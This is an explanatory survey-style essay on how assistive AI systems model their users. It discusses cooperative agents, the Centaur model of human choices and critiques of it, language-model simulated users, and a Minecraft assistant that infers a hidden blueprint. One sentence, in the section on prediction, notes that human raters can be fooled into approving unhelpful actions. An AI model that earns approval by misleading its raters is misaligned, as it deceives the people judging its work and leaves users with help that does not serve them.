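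In a study with 25 people, this agent was the only one of four to beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). But people often followed no clear convention. In one kitchen, only 2,349 of 5,000 situations the agent encountered with them matched a specific convention with a probability above 50%. The agent's strength may therefore come partly from practising in many different situations, whether or not its partners resembled people.

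Training an agent with partners who play in different ways doesn't prepare it for partners who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The proposed remedy is to include training partners with many preferences, even ones that lower the score. The designer then has to decide which preferences users might have, and so still specifies goals explicitly when choosing the partners.

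### Centaur, a model of human choices

The most ambitious case for prediction is Centaur, a model introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). (It is unrelated to the human–AI teams that Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski call centaurs.) The researchers wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened to that participant so far in the experiment.

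They tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data, and then on new experiments. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made. (These are geometric means, converted from the paper's log-likelihoods.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
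| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Three options where the most similar task had two | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 0.19 | 0.15 | – |

Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. None of the explicit models in the earlier sections covers nearly as wide a range of tasks.

The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for everyone. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally fit these models to each person separately, which would also make sense for an assistant. Centaur may pick up during a session that someone is choosing impulsively, but its training data never follow one person from one experiment to another, so they cannot show whether someone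 who is impulsive in one task will be impulsive in the next.

### Does Centaur use the task or just the pattern of choices?

People tend to repeat themselves, so a program can often predict their next choice without knowing what they are choosing between. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, examined the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of past choices, it did better than the cognitive models on two. But it always did worse than with the full text, so it was using some of what they removed.

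Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test with smaller models trained on the same data. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived as they removed parts of the text, averaged over 27 experiments:

| What the model received | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
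| Minimal instructions, with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" for what participants saw and earned | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −26% |

A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing. The strangeness of the altered text could explain some of the drop, but a model that relied only on past choices should have lost very little. The shortcut therefore explains the model's performance on some tasks, but probably not most.

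Oh and Gobet report less encouraging results on new tasks. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion. On 18 new experiments, only three of their 14 trained models beat the best model not trained on human choices. A user's everyday work probably differs from the training experiments even more than the 18 new ones did.

Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than simulating them. Suppose a person plays two slot machines for 100 rounds and switches once, after the better machine changes. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulation that follows this rule never switches. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicted choices in a similar task well, but in some simulated runs it kept playing the worse machine to the end. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it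 stuck with the old rule much more often than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself, and reported that it earned and explored about as much as people did in a task with two slot machines. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, didn't explore more when it had more rounds left. The disagreement matters because an assistant that plans ahead has to simulate its user over several steps.

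According to O'Grady (2025), critics also object that Centaur lacks ordinary human limits, pointing out that it can recall more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that absurd instructions produce wildly implausible behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the same method could fit almost any data with some regularity, human or not, and so models behaviour without modelling cognition. An assistant doesn't need a theory of the mind for its own sake, but it does need a user model with realistic memory limits to predict when somebody needs a reminder.

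### Language models as stand-ins for users

Developers increasingly test assistants on users played by a language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic these simulated users are. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same assistant.

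Their index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six measures. Four compare the behaviour of people and simulators: style, how they give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The other two compare how often the assistant succeeds and how users rate it. The behavioural score for each habit is twice the smaller of the two rates divided by their sum. If people say "please" in 20% of messages and a simulator does so in 60%, the score is 2 × 20 / 80, or 50%.

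| Who plays the customer | Index |
|---|---|
| Other people | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.0 |
| UserLM-8B, trained to simulate users | 62.0 |

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the assistant made a mistake, they tried something else without objecting, whereas real people pushed back. The assistant therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. GPT-5.1 also overrated how human-like the assistant was by 55% of the rating scale. These models are no longer the newest, but outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

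Even a perfect score for behaviour would not guarantee realistic individuals, because the index compares averages. If half of real customers give every detail at once and half give them one at a time, a simulator whose customers all do something in between could match the average without resembling any real customer. Simulators also represent some groups worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the worst match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Simulated users also made the assistant look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones.

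One possible cause is the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, which found that this training makes models less like people. It may remove the confusion and impatience that designers most need to simulate.

A language model can also work on the assistant's side, inferring what a user wants or can cope with. Gena describes a robot that helps an older person with their daily medication. When the person hesitates and doesn't mention the pills, the robot considers whether they think they have taken them, have forgotten, or are avoiding the subject, and then asks a tactful question. A language model supplies the dialogue, while a separate module stores the possible explanations and their probabilities. Gena has not yet tested this with users, and the simulated customers above would be a poor test because they would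 probably say whether they had taken the pills.

### Why better prediction cannot identify a mistake

An office worker might press "Reply all" on a third of their emails. Even a model that predicted every one of these clicks could not determine whether the worker wants a wide audience or keeps hitting the wrong button, because both explanations predict the same clicks. This is an everyday example of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem. The difference matters because an assistant should select "Reply all" for the worker in the first case and ask before sending in the second.

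A defender of pure prediction could reply that the data should include more than clicks. If the worker often apologises afterwards, the "Reply all" was probably a slip. This is a good answer, but it assumes that an apology reveals what the worker wanted. Someone might apologise out of politeness for an email they meant to send to everyone.

Developers could also train a model to predict which actions users will rate highly, which is roughly how they train chat assistants on people's judgements of answers. But *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful actions. Raters have limited time and attention, so their ratings may contain the same kind of mistake that the designer wanted the ratings to reveal.

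Researchers can avoid much of this problem by giving people a goal and recording how they pursue it. Any action that doesn't serve the goal is then a mistake by definition, and a network can learn what mistakes people make.

### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues collected data like this in the building game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to work out the design while helping. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs, so the assistant can't consider them one by one.

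To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of the player. They recorded 18 sessions with five people, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions, and compared eight models. The table shows four of them alongside real players. The error is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to real players' actions when they built alone, so lower is better.

| Model of the player | Prediction error | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
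|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, roughly a softmax user | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The imitator predicted single actions best but built far too slowly when run alone, because its small errors accumulated. The researchers chose the version with search, which looks ahead for actions that would complete the blueprint but favours those that the imitator predicts are likely. This resembles the information-cost rule, with the user's default behaviour learned from data.

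The assistant uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, then searches through possible actions using these estimates. In a simulation with an imitation model as the player, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to predict and act at the same time, built at most 7%.

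Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the new assistant often removed the rest.

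This is some of the best evidence from real users for any method that plans under uncertainty about the goal, and both the people and the houses were new to the assistant. But the imitating assistant learned from only about nine sessions with a human helper, so its low rating is weak evidence against imitation on a larger scale. The method also depends on recording the mistakes people make when given a blueprint, and nobody can give the chemist from the first section a blueprint of the molecule they want.

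The recordings allow a small test of how help changes behaviour. When predicting people with a helper, an imitator trained on people building alone had an error of 2.15, compared with 2.06 for one trained on people with a helper. The difference is small, perhaps because helping someone place blocks doesn't change their plans much. An assistant that reorganised the whole task might change them more.

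Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task is done. Given what Zhou and colleagues found, an assistant trained like this could become very good at helping people who explain everything clearly at the start.

### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant could also avoid the question of what the user wants. In 2024, Myers and colleagues proposed one that tries to increase the user's *empowerment*, meaning how much the user's actions influence what happens next. One way to measure this is the mutual information between the user's action $A$ and the later situation $S^+$:

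$$I(A; S^+) = H(S^+) - H(S^+ \mid A).$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a person in a corridor is equally likely to try any of four doors, and three are locked. They end up in a room a quarter of the time and in the corridor otherwise, so the uncertainty about where they end up is 0.81 bits. If an assistant unlocks every door, it rises to 2 bits. The assistant has helped without knowing where the person was going. Myers and colleagues developed a way to learn such a measure in complex environments and applied it to Overcooked.

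This seems a good approach when the obstacle is in the world, like a locked door, but it is less suitable when the obstacle is the user's own limits. The walker who wants lunch at the vegetarian café does better on a route that avoids the donut shop, but an assistant that maximises options would keep the shop within reach. A hundred document templates give a user more options than five, but somebody who has to read them all may choose worse. The assistant also makes mistaken actions as powerful as intended ones, because it cannot tell them apart.

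### Learned components inside an explicit model

The Minecraft player model combines a known goal and explicit search with learned habits. Other hybrids use data to discover the explicit part. Binz and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a language model, records of people choosing between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 generated the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most accurate expert's rating to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more accurate expert had rated it positively.

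The researchers therefore replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, giving a short formula that a designer can read. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the score improved from 181.7 to 71.7, as good as Centaur's 72.5.

For example, suppose the best expert likes only product A, and the two weakest like only product B. Counting ratings gives A 1 point and B 2. The best-expert rule ranks the experts from best to worst and gives each one half the weight of the one above, so A gets 1 point and B gets 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. A user who puts 70% of the weight on the best-expert rule and 30% on counting scores A at 1 and B at 0.86, and chooses A. If the experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, independently, A is the better product with probability 0.72. A designer can therefore check whether this user's habit is a mistake, but only after assuming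 that the user wants the better product.

Designers can also start with a model based on theory and refine it with data. *Personalizing Human-Agent Interaction Through Cognitive Models* (Schürmann and Beckerle, 2020) describes earlier work that trained neural networks first on behaviour simulated by cognitive models and then on data from real people, which improved predictions of human decisions. This approach helps most when real data are scarce, as in the menu study by Hämäläinen and colleagues.

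A readable rule is most useful when the assistant changes the situation. Suppose a shopping assistant starts hiding the two weakest experts to save the user effort. The formula predicts that B's score will fall to zero and that more people will choose A. A network trained only on pages with four experts may also get this right, as Centaur did when a task gained a third option, but the designer can't tell in advance whether it will. The formula could fail too, for instance if users become suspicious about the missing ratings, but the designer would then know which assumption to change.
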